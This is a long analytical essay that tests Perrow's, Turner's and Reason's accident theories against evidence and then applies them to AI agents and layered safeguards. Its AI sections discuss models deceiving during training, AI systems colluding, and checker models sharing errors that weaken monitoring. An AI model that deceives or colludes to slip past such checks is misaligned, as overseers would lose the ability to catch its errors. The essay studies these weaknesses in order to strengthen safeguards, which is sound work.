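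The tests could not reveal the mistake because engineers had designed them using the same beliefs. They assumed the number of flights determined how quickly the metal fatigued, so they simulated the flights but not the years of aging or the exposure to salt. They also assumed engine blades would make the largest holes, so they tested for blade damage.

Nothing unusual happened on the flight to set off the accident. The structure had weakened until normal conditions could break it, as with the nut on Flight 261 or the tip at Aberfan.

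### A new category, and a dispute about maintenance

Perrow would have called this a component failure accident, because one large part failed from metal fatigue, a familiar cause. It was not a system accident, which requires several small failures to interact. He thought component failure accidents were avoidable in principle, if engineers tested and inspected carefully enough. Turner would have looked for warnings that people had misread. Downer argues that neither view fits, because inspectors could have looked straight at the small cracks without seeing a warning. According to the best theory available, such cracks were harmless.

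He therefore proposed a category called the epistemic accident, which happens because a belief about a technology proves false, even though people had good reasons to hold it beforehand.

The US National Transportation Safety Board took a less forgiving view and blamed Aloha's maintenance programme, which it called deficient. The airline replied that the aircraft complied with all the relevant federal requirements, and that the report wrongly made its maintenance seem unusual. Downer mostly sides with the airline. He says that maintenance always looks messier on close inspection than on paper, and he considers it significant that the report led to few penalties, if any.

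The lack of penalties is weak evidence, because regulators who had approved the programme had their own reasons to be lenient. Downer also mentions that the industry had long known that imperfections in early 737s caused the skin to crack. The false belief was about how quickly the cracks could become dangerous. Even inspectors who shared that belief might have prevented the accident if they had found more of the cracks and had them repaired. Flight 243 may therefore have been partly an epistemic accident and partly a maintenance failure. Downer accepts that people will disagree about the case and says he uses it as an illustration rather than proof.

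### Perrow's accidents and Downer's

Downer compares his category with Perrow's as follows.

| | Normal accidents | Epistemic accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Can people foresee them? | No | No |
| Where are they likelier? | In complex, tightly coupled systems | In highly innovative systems |
| Will the same accident happen again? | Probably not | Probably, until engineers find the false belief |
| Do they overturn engineering beliefs? | Rarely | Yes |
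| Can engineers learn much from them? | No | Yes |

An accident caused by a false belief is more likely to recur than one caused by a rare combination of faults, because the belief affects every aircraft built on it. In 1954 a de Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner, broke up and fell into the sea. Investigators could not work out why, and four months later another Comet broke up in the same way. They then discovered that the corners of its square windows concentrated stress on the metal. Aircraft have had rounded windows ever since. After the Aloha accident, engineers also changed their view of how cracks grow, and Downer says no similar accident has happened since.

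This makes epistemic accidents less depressing than Perrow's, although the first one still does harm. It also gives engineers a reason to be conservative. Aircraft makers were slow to replace aluminium with newer composite materials because they would have lost the benefit of decades of experience with aluminium. Perrow, by contrast, thought that exotic new materials had helped make aircraft safer. In Downer's view, a new material (or a new kind of AI model) is risky partly because people have had little time to discover their mistakes about it.

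Oddly, his own main example was a conventional aluminium aircraft. Its novelty was its age, since few 737s had been in service longer. This suggests a broader version of his claim, that false beliefs are most dangerous wherever people go beyond their experience. People can do that by keeping an old machine in service or launching a familiar rocket on an unusually cold morning, as well as by building something new.

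Downer argues that epistemic accidents must exist even if Flight 243 was not one. Some accidents result from false beliefs, and even the best-tested beliefs may be false, because no test reproduces the world exactly. The argument is convincing, but like Perrow's for inevitability, it does not show how often such accidents happen. Downer himself says that many accidents, perhaps most, have organisational causes.

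He also admits that companies could use the idea to escape blame, and offers no simple rule for deciding which accidents qualify. One reasonable criterion is whether anybody with access to the same evidence had already questioned the belief. *Challenger* clearly does not qualify, because Ray had rejected the joint's design more than eight years before. Moerdijk comes closer, because everyone at the plant believed that the pellets were safe and tests had once supported this. But the pellets had changed since the tests, and Shell had already had similar incidents at other plants.

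An accident that does pass the test is a problem for Turner, whose theory is mostly about warnings that people had and did not use. He did leave some room for such accidents. A summary of his work quoted in *Disaster Incubation* puts "completely unknown" information first among the obstacles to preventing disasters. Perrow's belief that some accidents are unavoidable still holds, but he was wrong to confine them to complex, tightly coupled systems.

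Reason's idea of a latent condition fits Flight 243 well, since the false belief and the faulty glue had both been there for years. His advice is harder to follow, because an inspector who shares a false belief will not recognise it as a weakness. Inspectors can still check whether a machine is being used in ways its tests did not cover. An inspector who knew nothing about how cracks join could have noticed that Boeing had tested a dry fuselage, while Aloha's had spent 19 years beside the sea.

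## Can latent conditions be recognised before the accident?

Before the 1988 accident, the dry fuselage was one of many differences between Boeing's tests and Aloha's working aircraft. Most of those differences presumably never mattered, so this one would have been harder to single out then than it is now. Much the same is true of the timetable of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* and the valves at Three Mile Island. All systems have flaws, but investigators mostly look for them in systems that have failed, when they already know the outcome. "Latent condition" could therefore be little more than a name for whatever flaws they find.

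This does little harm to the claim that latent conditions exist. Inspectors find shut valves and worn parts every day, and *Simulation-based clinical systems testing for healthcare spaces* describes how hospital teams rehearse patient care in a space to find and correct weaknesses in its design. But almost any organisation has hundreds of weaknesses, so showing that they exist achieves very little. Reason's advice also requires two claims that are much harder to support: that people can pick out the dangerous weaknesses in advance, and that removing them lowers the accident rate.

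### What knowing the outcome does

Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist then at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, ran the best-known experiments on hindsight. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper, describes how he gave about 370 students short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each account had four possible endings. Some students read only the account, while others also read a sentence that presented one of the endings as true, although three times out of four it was false. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the account.

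In all 24 comparisons, students thought an ending was more likely if they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Among English-speaking students, for example, those who did not know how the war ended gave the British a 33.8% chance of victory, while those who had read that the British won gave them 57.2%.

The ending also changed which facts seemed relevant, which matters more for accident inquiries. The account of the war mentioned that British officers became cautious only after some sharp defeats. Hebrew-speaking participants who had read that the British won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who had read that the Gurkhas won rated it at 4.11. An investigator going through a ferry company's files also has to judge how relevant each memo is.

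Fischhoff then asked 80 other students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. Another 94 students tried to guess the answers of students who did not know the ending, and reading the ending raised their guesses by 8.7 points.

Some of the change in the first experiment could be reasonable. Fischhoff imagines a judge who knows of four identical wars, two of which the Gurkhas won. If they win a fifth, the judge can fairly put their chances above 50%. An accident is likewise some evidence that the conditions before it were dangerous. But this does not justify the 80 students' estimates, because Fischhoff had asked them what they would have thought if they had not known the outcome.

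Later results are mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of attempts to repeat the work, lists one success, in 2021, with 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and two failures, in 2024 and 2025. *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* found the reverse for some judgements. After learning an outcome, participants judged it less foreseeable and less inevitable, although they misremembered their earlier expectations as closer to what had happened.

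People may also be better at correcting for hindsight than Fischhoff thought. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who knew the outcome initially gave it a probability of 58.85%. When asked to judge without hindsight, they lowered it to 49.22%, which was about the right correction.

Hindsight bias is probably real, since *Complexity in simulation-based education* mentions a review that identified more than 800 articles on it. But a shift of about ten points would not make a harmless timetable look like the obvious cause of a shipwreck. Hindsight also cannot have changed what people wrote before an accident, such as Dunn's memo about Davis-Besse or Boisjoly's warning about the O-rings, though it can affect which old memos investigators quote.

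### The systems that did not fail

The choice of cases is a more serious problem than hindsight. Bills and colleagues report that Perrow called inquiries "left censored" because they omit similar systems that did not fail.

Suppose a country has 1,000 chemical plants, ten of them explode, and investigators find overdue maintenance at six of the ten. How strongly this implicates overdue maintenance depends on how many of the 1,000 plants were behind on it.

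| Plants with overdue maintenance | Share of these that exploded | Share of the other plants that exploded |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3% | 0.5% |
| 600 | 1% | 1% |
| 800 | 0.75% | 2% |

Suppose that ten of 1,000 plants have accidents, and that the accident reports find overdue maintenance at six of the ten. If 200 of the 1,000 plants were behind on maintenance, those plants had six times the accident risk of the others. If 600 were behind, the risk was the same in both groups. If 800 were behind, the plants with overdue maintenance had the lower risk, perhaps because maintenance crews sometimes leave valves shut. The ten reports would be the same in all three cases, so they cannot show by themselves whether overdue maintenance is associated with a higher risk.

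Even if only 200 plants had a backlog, 194 of them (97%) did not explode. Predicting an explosion at every one would therefore have been wrong in most cases, and a manager who ignored the backlog would usually not have had an explosion.

Turner's 84 reports, Reason's case histories and the nuclear industry's root-cause figures all have this gap. So do most studies that use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which turns Reason's model into a checklist for coding accidents. HFACS has four levels: unsafe acts, preconditions for unsafe acts, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) Applications in Transportation Human Factors*, which reviews 15 years of research, calls it one of the most widely adopted frameworks for analysing accidents.

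A typical example is *Human Error Analysis and Modeling of Medication-Related Adverse Events in Taiwan*, which coded 37 cases at one hospital. The most common organisational factor was the hospital's processes, with a rate of about 48%. This could help guide the hospital, but without similar figures for patients who got the right drug, nobody can tell whether those processes made mistakes more likely.

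Inglis, Smithson and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluation of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, assessed HFACS as a predictive model for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau and listed associations between its factors. Associations among accidents might show, for instance, that poor supervision tends to go with a certain kind of pilot error, but they cannot show that poorly supervised pilots have more accidents. More recently, *An integrated analysis method for critical human factors and paths*, on accidents in chemical storage, called HFACS "essentially a qualitative tool" that needs other methods for quantitative work.

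Some researchers have tried to use HFACS to identify risks before an accident. *Development of an HFACS-based risk assessment indicator system for unplanned endotracheal extubation* aims to measure the risk that an intensive care patient's breathing tube will come out by accident. The researchers drew up a list of indicators from the literature and past cases, and a panel of experts revised it over two rounds. This is a sensible way to start, but it shows only what experts believe. Experts can agree and still be wrong, as Boeing's engineers were about cracks. The indicators still need to be tested by checking whether patients with high scores later have more unplanned extubations.

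### The test Reason set

Reason asked for much the same thing in 1990, because he knew that his pathogen metaphor would fail if people could recognise latent failures only after an accident. He wanted general indicators of a system's health, like blood pressure or a white cell count. Researchers would then have to show that these were clearly connected to accidents across many kinds of system.

James Reason could already cite one encouraging result. In 1983 Urban Kjellén reported a comparison of safe and unsafe companies matched on other variables. Top managers' concern for safety best distinguished the two groups, followed by whether the company had an effective system for handling safety information. The comparison included companies that had not failed, which Perrow found missing from inquiries. But a good record may also make it easier for managers to say that safety comes first, and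 Reason gives no figures for how well either measure distinguished the companies.

### Complexity in refineries and light switches

Perrow's theory should be easier to test in this way than Reason's, because an engineer can count a plant's parts and connections before anything goes wrong. But *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) noted that there had been very few tests since Perrow's book came out in 1984.

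Frederick Wolf, of Pacific Lutheran University, measured the complexity of American oil refineries in his doctoral research, which Sammarco (2005) summarises in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*. Wolf represented each refinery as a set of processing units joined by pipes, with nodes where the pipes met or where operators measured and controlled the flow. From these he calculated an index of complexity, meant to represent the greatest number of different states the refinery could be in. Refineries that were complex and tightly coupled had more accidental releases of hazardous material, and more fires and explosions.

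Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, studied 70 refineries from 1993 to 1997 and also treated their resources as an organisational factor in coupling. The idea is that a company on a tight budget has less slack. He found a statistically significant relationship between the refineries' resources and how often they accidentally released hazardous substances (p = 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce a relationship at least this strong about once in a hundred times). He suggested that tight coupling might come from managers' budgets as well as from the chemistry.

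These are some of the best tests of any of the three theories, because Wolf started with refineries rather than accidents. But "validated" is too strong a word for the results. A refinery with more units and pipes has more places to leak, so we would expect more releases even without Perrow's theory. A refinery short of money may put off repairs, which is a latent condition in Reason's sense, so the result on resources supports Reason about as well as it supports Perrow. To favour Perrow in particular, Wolf would have needed to show that the extra releases came from small failures interacting in unexpected ways. A count of releases cannot show this, and Perrow himself estimated that most accidents have simpler causes.

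Sammarco, an engineer at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, wanted a measure of complexity that would work for any computerised system. He had 32 volunteers use two versions of a simulated office lighting control system, one more complex than the other, and rate how predictable, observable and usable each was. He compared their ratings with 15 measurements of the system's structure, such as the number of independent paths from its inputs to its outputs.

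Five of the 15 measurements correlated with the ratings. In the first of three sets of tasks, the median rating for predictability was 2.42 out of 5 for the complex version and 4.38 for the simpler one. Sammarco excluded four volunteers who gave high ratings almost throughout, because the observers' notes did not match their answers. This was reasonable, but it probably made the difference between the versions look larger.

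The experiment supports Perrow's belief that operators find complex systems harder to understand. It does not show that complex systems have more accidents, because the test used a simulated light switch, which could not cause one. Sammarco warned that nobody could predict outcomes from the measurements alone, because he had not developed a mathematical model to do so. He also did not know whether the results would hold for other systems or people, since he had tested only one system, mostly on people with technical jobs.

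### Asking the staff

Tripod Delta, a survey of an organisation's weaknesses, is the most direct attempt to meet Reason's test. Cambon, Guarnieri and Groeneweg (2006), in *Towards a new tool for measuring Safety Management Systems performance*, trace it to a research programme that Shell began in 1986 with Leiden University and the University of Manchester, where Reason worked. Hudson (1994), in *TRIPOD DELTA*, describes it as a way to carry out safety "health checks".

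The method sorts latent failures into eleven risk factors. Ten, including poor design, poor training and incompatible goals, make trouble more likely, and the eleventh is a lack of defences against it. Staff answer anonymous questions drawn from a set of about 1,500. A typical question is whether, in the past four weeks, they have had to work with procedures containing conflicting information. This is a good question because people can answer it from memory without guessing how dangerous the conflict is.

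Cambon and colleagues write that field studies have shown that the risk factors are valid for all industrial applications. They cite a book by Groeneweg, one of the method's developers.

A later hospital study, which Groeneweg also co-wrote, was more cautious. In *The ecometric properties of a measurement instrument for prospective risk analysis*, van Schoten, Baines and colleagues (2014) gave a shorter version of the questionnaire, with five risk factors and 75 questions, to 626 staff in 13 departments of two Dutch hospitals. The answers were mostly consistent with one another. But only between 3.7% and 8.5% of the variation in scores came from differences between departments, and the rest from differences between individuals. On incompatible goals, for example, the departments' averages all fell between 2.01 and 2.24 on a five-point scale.

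The departments may have been about equally safe, or the survey may not be sensitive enough to detect a difference. Either way, a hospital could not use these scores to decide which department to worry about. The researchers also did not compare the scores with how many patients came to harm, the comparison Reason had asked for.

In 2003, staff on Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil and gas platform, completed a survey of safety culture, and in 2004 the platform had a very serious incident. Antonsen's *Assessing safety culture* compared the survey with two investigations of the incident. *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022) reports that Antonsen found the survey had made the platform's safety culture look better than it was.

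In a similar case, Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues surveyed a Dutch air force helicopter squadron in 2013, and 31 of its 76 members replied. For each of 28 topics, respondents chose which of five descriptions best fitted their squadron, corresponding to Hudson's five levels of safety culture, from "pathological" to "generative". A few weeks later, one of the squadron's helicopters hit a light post with its rotor blades while taxiing. The squadron had scored very well on balancing safety against the mission and on when to break rules, but the accident investigators named both as causes.

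This counts against the survey, but the paper's title claims too much. Two cases cannot establish that good scores predict accidents. The researchers also chose the squadron's case because an accident had followed the survey, which is the kind of selection Perrow objected to in accident inquiries. The paper includes no squadrons that scored well and had no accident. The survey may also have been right and the investigators wrong, since they knew about the collision with the light post when they judged the squadron's attitude to rules. The survey results did contain a hint of trouble, because 32% of respondents reported that people also broke rules for operational advantage.

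Other surveys have done better with small accidents. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues cite work from 2000 in which Dov Zohar found a link between staff's views of safety and minor injuries. People can usually find a specific flaw in advance if they know how to test for it, as with a valve or a warning light. There is only weak evidence that anyone can measure an organisation's general tendency to have disasters. Researchers could learn more by planting flaws and seeing who finds them, as some have done by planting a flaw in a language model and having teams of auditors look for it.

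### Near misses and minor injuries

Because disasters are rare, safety managers usually count more common events. Reason complained that most companies relied on figures for accidents and lost working time, which came too late to prevent the events they recorded. Some also audited unsafe acts, but the results usually went no higher than supervisors. He rarely saw a company collect information about latent failures.

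Frequent, minor injuries also dominate injury figures, which hides what companies could learn about serious ones, as Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues point out. A warehouse can halve its hand injuries without anyone checking the sprinkler valve. If small and large accidents have different causes, Zohar's result is weak evidence about disasters, and the refinery figures may have the same weakness if most of the releases were small.

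Near misses are more promising because they can involve the same flaw as a disaster. The lorry that grounded at Leominster revealed the danger that later killed eleven people at Hixon, and the incident at Davis-Besse revealed the danger behind the later accident at Three Mile Island. But people remember these near misses because a disaster followed. To learn how much warning near misses give, researchers would have to take every near miss of a certain kind that nobody acted on and count how many were followed by something worse.

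The number of reported near misses is also hard to interpret. A rise may mean that a site has become more dangerous, or that its staff have started to report things they used to keep quiet about. If a manager rewards low numbers, staff will probably report fewer near misses. The content of the reports is more useful than the total, since one report of a stuck relief valve at an identical reactor matters more than a hundred about wet floors.

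### Does removing latent conditions prevent accidents?

Latent conditions in simple equipment, such as a sprinkler valve, can almost certainly be recognised before an accident, and the American rule on hidden failures in aircraft relies on this.

There is much less evidence on whether organisational conditions, such as poor training or an overambitious timetable, can be recognised before an accident. One reason is that safe industries have too few accidents to show whether safety is changing. Lofquist, writing about Norwegian aviation, quotes a 2005 government review which concluded that safety had remained high while the industry was reorganising. The review added that accidents and serious incidents were so rare that any change was difficult, if not impossible, to measure.

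An invented example shows how much data a proper trial would need. Suppose one plant in a hundred has a major accident each year, and a programme to remove latent conditions would halve this rate. Researchers would need to see about 68 accidents to have a four in five chance of a statistically significant result. They would have to follow about 450 plants with the programme and 450 without it for ten years to see that many.

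Simpler comparisons can mislead. Companies tend to start safety programmes after a bad year, and an unusually bad year is normally followed by a better one even if nobody does anything. A company that averages three accidents a year and starts a programme after a year with six will probably see the number fall. Companies also tend to change several things at once. A new safety director may buy better equipment, retrain the staff and drop the most dangerous contracts, and nobody can tell from the accident rate which of these helped.

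Removing latent conditions can still be worthwhile. Better training and realistic timetables are cheap compared with a disaster, and they often have other benefits. But nobody seems to have directly tested Reason's claim that safety specialists would achieve more by removing latent conditions than by preventing active failures.

### A fair test of Turner's theory

Turner's theory is the least tested of the three, although it may be the easiest to protect against hindsight. Researchers would have to write down what counts as a discrepant event before looking at any outcomes. They would then need records that organisations made at the time, both from places that later had disasters and from similar places that did not.

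Warnings at companies with and without disasters could be compared using reports that every company in an industry has to send to its regulator, such as those from American nuclear plants. Inquiry files would be unsuitable because an inquiry can make a company hand over its memos, but nobody does this to a company where nothing has happened. The company with the disaster would therefore always appear to have had more warnings. The reports to regulators would still miss some of what Turner cared about, including conversations like the one at the water cooler at Babcock and Wilcox.

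Readers who did not know which organisations had failed would then read the reports, with the names removed, and count the events that conflicted with each organisation's stated beliefs about its hazards. The researchers would probably have to include severe near misses as well as disasters to get enough cases. They would also have to allow for candid organisations writing more down.

If Turner was right, organisations heading for disaster should have more discrepant events than other organisations, and the number should grow as the disaster approaches. The same records could test his claim that the last error is relatively unimportant. If that claim is correct, both groups should have had about the same number of ordinary slips and breakdowns, since both had plenty of events that could have set off a disaster. If the organisations that failed had many more slips but no more discrepant events,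 Heinrich's advice to concentrate on the step just before the accident would look better than Turner's.

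## Arguments for applying the three theories to AI

Hindsight is less of a problem for those who have applied the theories to AI, because most of them were warning about accidents that had not happened yet. But without an accident to examine, they have to decide which system they mean, and "AI" can refer to at least three. The model is the trained program. The product is the model and what surrounds it, such as filters, tools, passwords and the people who approve its actions. The organisation is the company or public body that builds or uses the product.

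*Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) gives an example that shows why the level matters. Police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events. It found 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of its alarms were wrong. Dietterich thought a police force could cope with this if officers checked every alarm carefully. He did not think an officer confronting an armed person could cope if the same technology were in a body camera. The model might be identical in both cases, but officers at a public event have time to check.

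### Perrow's two dimensions

Matthijs Maas, then at the University of Copenhagen, argued in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (2018) that AI had both of the properties Perrow considered dangerous, because many AI programs are too opaque for operators to anticipate their behaviour and act too fast for anyone to stop an error from spreading. He added that safety features can fail in unexpected ways, and that people trust automation too readily. In 2003, for example, Patriot air defences in Iraq shot down friendly aircraft, and he warned that operators of such systems may approve incorrect requests out of habit. He also doubted that people would always recognise near misses involving AI, which would make it hard to learn from them.

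Most of this concerns the product that an AI program is part of, since the program's speed matters only if its output is connected to something. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) makes this point explicit with a method that scores coupling and complexity from 1 to 5. The method also covers how long an output takes to have an effect, how well people can observe the system, how often they do, and how easily they could correct a fault. Analysts repeat the assessment with the system's boundary drawn in different places. In a chemical plant, they might assess an AI program's effect on a valve and then its effect on the reaction downstream. This is more useful than Perrow's chart, which placed each industry at a single point, but the scores still depend on the analyst's judgement.

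*Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) added two dimensions to Perrow's. One is availability. Few people can build a nuclear reactor, but almost anyone can get an AI model, so an accident could start in many more places. The other is incompleteness, meaning that developers release AI systems that work only up to a certain standard and do worse in unfamiliar situations. Both are good reasons to expect more accidents, but not system accidents in particular. When an incomplete model gives a wrong answer and somebody relies on it, Perrow would probably call the result a component failure accident.

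Bianchi and colleagues also treat the 175 billion adjustable numbers in GPT-3, an early language model, as a sign of complexity. Perrow cared less about how many parts a system had than about whether they interacted in ways that surprised its operators. A model that nobody understands can still be part of a simple product, such as one that suggests subject lines for emails. (They also say that Chernobyl unfolded much as Perrow had outlined, although he excluded it from his theory.)

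### From chatbots to teams of agents

In 2023 Bianchi and colleagues wrote that AI models were "not tightly coupled", because few systems connected one model to another. They expected this to change, and it soon did. *Normal accidents, artificial life, and meaningful human control*, a comment on their paper, pointed out that OpenAI had begun to support plug-ins, which link a model to other services. By April 2026, according to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), models could write and run code, manage files and carry out tasks across several applications, with less human oversight than before. A chatbot's mistake usually does harm only after somebody has read it and acted on it, but an agent can act on its own mistake without that delay.

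Agents also interact with one another, and *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) states that a system of agents can be unsafe even if each agent is safe. *The CASE Framework* (2026) cites an experiment in which groups of 24 to 200 language-model agents repeatedly played coordination games. The groups developed shared conventions, as well as collective biases that no individual agent had and that tests of each agent alone would have missed. *EAIR* (2026) cites work on fifteen such risks, including conformity and behaviour resembling collusion, which existing safeguards on individual agents did not prevent.

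These results support Perrow's second premise, that parts can combine in ways nobody has listed. They are weaker evidence about accidents, since a group of agents can settle on an odd convention without harming anyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably says that applying Perrow to a particular AI deployment requires an account of the relevant interactions. Amazon gave such an account of its 2025 outage, but most of the papers on AI do not.

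*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025) describes a hypothetical scenario in which a large provider has a minor fault and many companies' agents automatically rent servers from other cloud firms. The surge then triggers the agents at those firms. This is plausible because too many machines also requested the same thing at once during the recovery from the Amazon outage.

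Agents might prevent many small accidents but make the remaining ones worse. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), a post on an engineering blog, explains that a control system has to be more complex to handle more situations. The added complexity makes the system harder for people to understand, which matters most when it faces a situation it cannot handle.

### How much slack is left?

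Maas allowed for an exception. If an AI program advises a court on sentencing, for example, people act on the advice slowly enough to have some chance of noticing errors. Many uses of AI are still like this.

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes a broader case for slack. It predicts that AI will transform the economy over decades and that people and organisations will mostly remain in control. Slow adoption would give regulators and companies time to learn from early accidents. But Perrow's coupling is about the minutes or hours after something goes wrong, and a company that is slow to adopt an agent may still give it the power to delete a database in a second.

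Figures on what agents do are more relevant. According to Darwin's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?*, Anthropic found that 80% of the actions taken by agents using its models through its programming interface came from agents with some kind of safeguard. About 73% of the actions appeared to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8% were irreversible. Nearly half of all tool use was in software engineering, where people can usually test a change and undo it.

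This is good evidence that most agent actions leave room for correction, but a single task can involve many actions. If an agent takes 100 actions to finish a task and irreversible ones occur at random, about 55% of tasks will include at least one (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). In practice, irreversible actions probably cluster in certain jobs, and most do no harm, since even sending an ordinary email counts as one. A reversible mistake also leaves slack only if somebody notices it before other systems act on it.

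Bianchi and colleagues suggest loosening the coupling with a screen that asks the user to confirm each action. This would work well for an action that comes up once a week. Someone who sees the screen a hundred times a day will probably start approving requests out of habit, as Maas feared. Perrow's theory therefore fits a network of agents with wide permissions much better than it fits a drafting tool, even if the same model runs both.

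### Reason and the independence of safeguards

People who apply Reason to AI mostly use the Swiss cheese model and leave out his account of where the holes come from. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends several independent, overlapping layers of defence, including some outside the AI model, such as controls on training data. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles and that Google DeepMind appeals to it in its plans for preventing misuse.

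Safeguards protect better when their failures are independent. If ten safeguards each fail one time in ten, and their failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, they all fail together one time in ten, and nine of the safeguards add nothing. Even a partly shared weakness removes much of the benefit, as it did with the warehouse's two valves.

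Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques, which are methods for making a model behave as people intend, and asked which of seven conditions could defeat each one. Five of the techniques are relatively affordable:

- In human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they rate highly.
- In AI feedback, another model does the rating, using written principles.
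- In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model.
- In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- In representation engineering, researchers find patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and alter them.

| Could this condition defeat the technique? | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
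|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will not pay the cost of safety | No | No | No | Unclear | No |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model learns to deceive early in training | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
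| The model generalises dangerously from its training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have almost the same weaknesses, so using all three adds much less protection than using three techniques with different weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, since only dangerous generalisation could defeat both. But Dung and Mai knew of no one who had built debate into a leading general-purpose model. They rate two more expensive techniques as less vulnerable, although their table and text are inconsistent about whether deception or collusion could defeat one of them, iterated amplification.

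The table comes from reasoning rather than experiments, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. A "yes" means only that the chance of failure is not negligible, so two techniques with the same weakness may still fail on different occasions. The analysis also covers only the model. Safeguards in the product can depend less on training, because a model that has learned to deceive its developers still cannot delete files without permission to do so.

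### When one model checks another

Developers often build products in which a second language model checks the first. This safeguard is less independent than a file permission, and it helps only if the second model does not make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. On one public set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another set, answered by 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A model marking other models' answers tended to overrate those weaker than itself, because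 it accepted the mistakes they shared with it.

The comparison with chance probably exaggerates the problem a little. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so people answering independently would also agree on them more often than chance. But for a developer who needs one model to check another, shared errors are a problem whatever their cause.

A developer also needs to know how often both models are wrong in the first place. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured this by giving 15 models true and false claims and counting how often two of them accepted the same false one. If each accepts a share *p* of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both accept

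p² + ρp(1 − p)

of them. Suppose each checker accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4%. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8%. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this only to 8.2%, whereas reducing each checker's error rate to 15% lowers it to 6.8%.

The experiments showed much the same. Gorbett and colleagues used two kinds of simple classifier to read the models' judgements from their internal activity. With one kind, pairing models from different families instead of the same family cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other kind, shared acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The researchers also cite a finding that a panel of nine leading models, used as judges, provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

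Maas recommended varied AI designs, and Dietterich wanted ensembles of diverse models so that an error in one would matter less. Their advice was reasonable in 2018, but these results suggest that buying models from different companies helps much less than they might have hoped. The experiments used fixed claims, and shared errors may be more common when one model judges text that another wrote. Choosing a more accurate checker seems to help more, although Kim's results suggest that its remaining errors will be more like those of other models.

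A person and an AI model may catch more hazards together than either would alone. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that AI adds a useful layer of defence, or slice in the Swiss cheese model, because it does not get tired or grow used to danger. In its example, a researcher spots 80% of hazards and an AI assistant spots 70%. If their misses are independent, both miss only 6%. The claim that human and AI errors are "entirely distinct" is too strong, since a well-hidden hazard may be hard for both to see. The researcher may also become less careful. But even if the researcher's rate fell to 60%, the two would miss only 12% with independent misses, compared with the 20% the researcher used to miss alone. A partly independent layer can still be worth having, but multiplying the failure rates will not give a reliable estimate of what the pair misses.

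### Turner and the organisations that build AI

The arguments for applying Turner's theory to AI, like the theory itself, are about organisations. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that AI developers are neglecting lessons from past disasters. (AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy.) They describe companies that work in a permanent rush, discourage bad news, and leave users to catch errors. They also object that developers treat good benchmark scores as proof of safety, when a benchmark tests only the model and safety depends on the whole system.

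That belief about benchmarks is an example of what Turner looked for, precautions that people trust more than they should. One of the cases in Kroll and colleagues also fits his theory well. Developers built a program to identify patients who needed extra care, and used the cost of past treatment to measure how ill each patient was. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on other patients with the same conditions, so the program underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias, but they did not see that their measure would cause it.

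Kroll and colleagues' general diagnosis fits Turner's theory less well. They say that people knew about the hazards behind past disasters but failed to act for political and economic reasons, whereas Turner's incubation excludes warnings that people understood. This affects the remedy, because better information helps a company that misreads warnings but not one that understands them and releases the product anyway. For the second kind of company, Kroll and colleagues recommend that managers agree in advance which objections will stop a release. Large internet companies already do something similar for reliability by setting a limit on failures, beyond which engineers can delay new features. But those companies have a financial reason to do so, since they lose money when their services go down. Kroll and colleagues accept that regulators would have to intervene where safety conflicts with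 profit.

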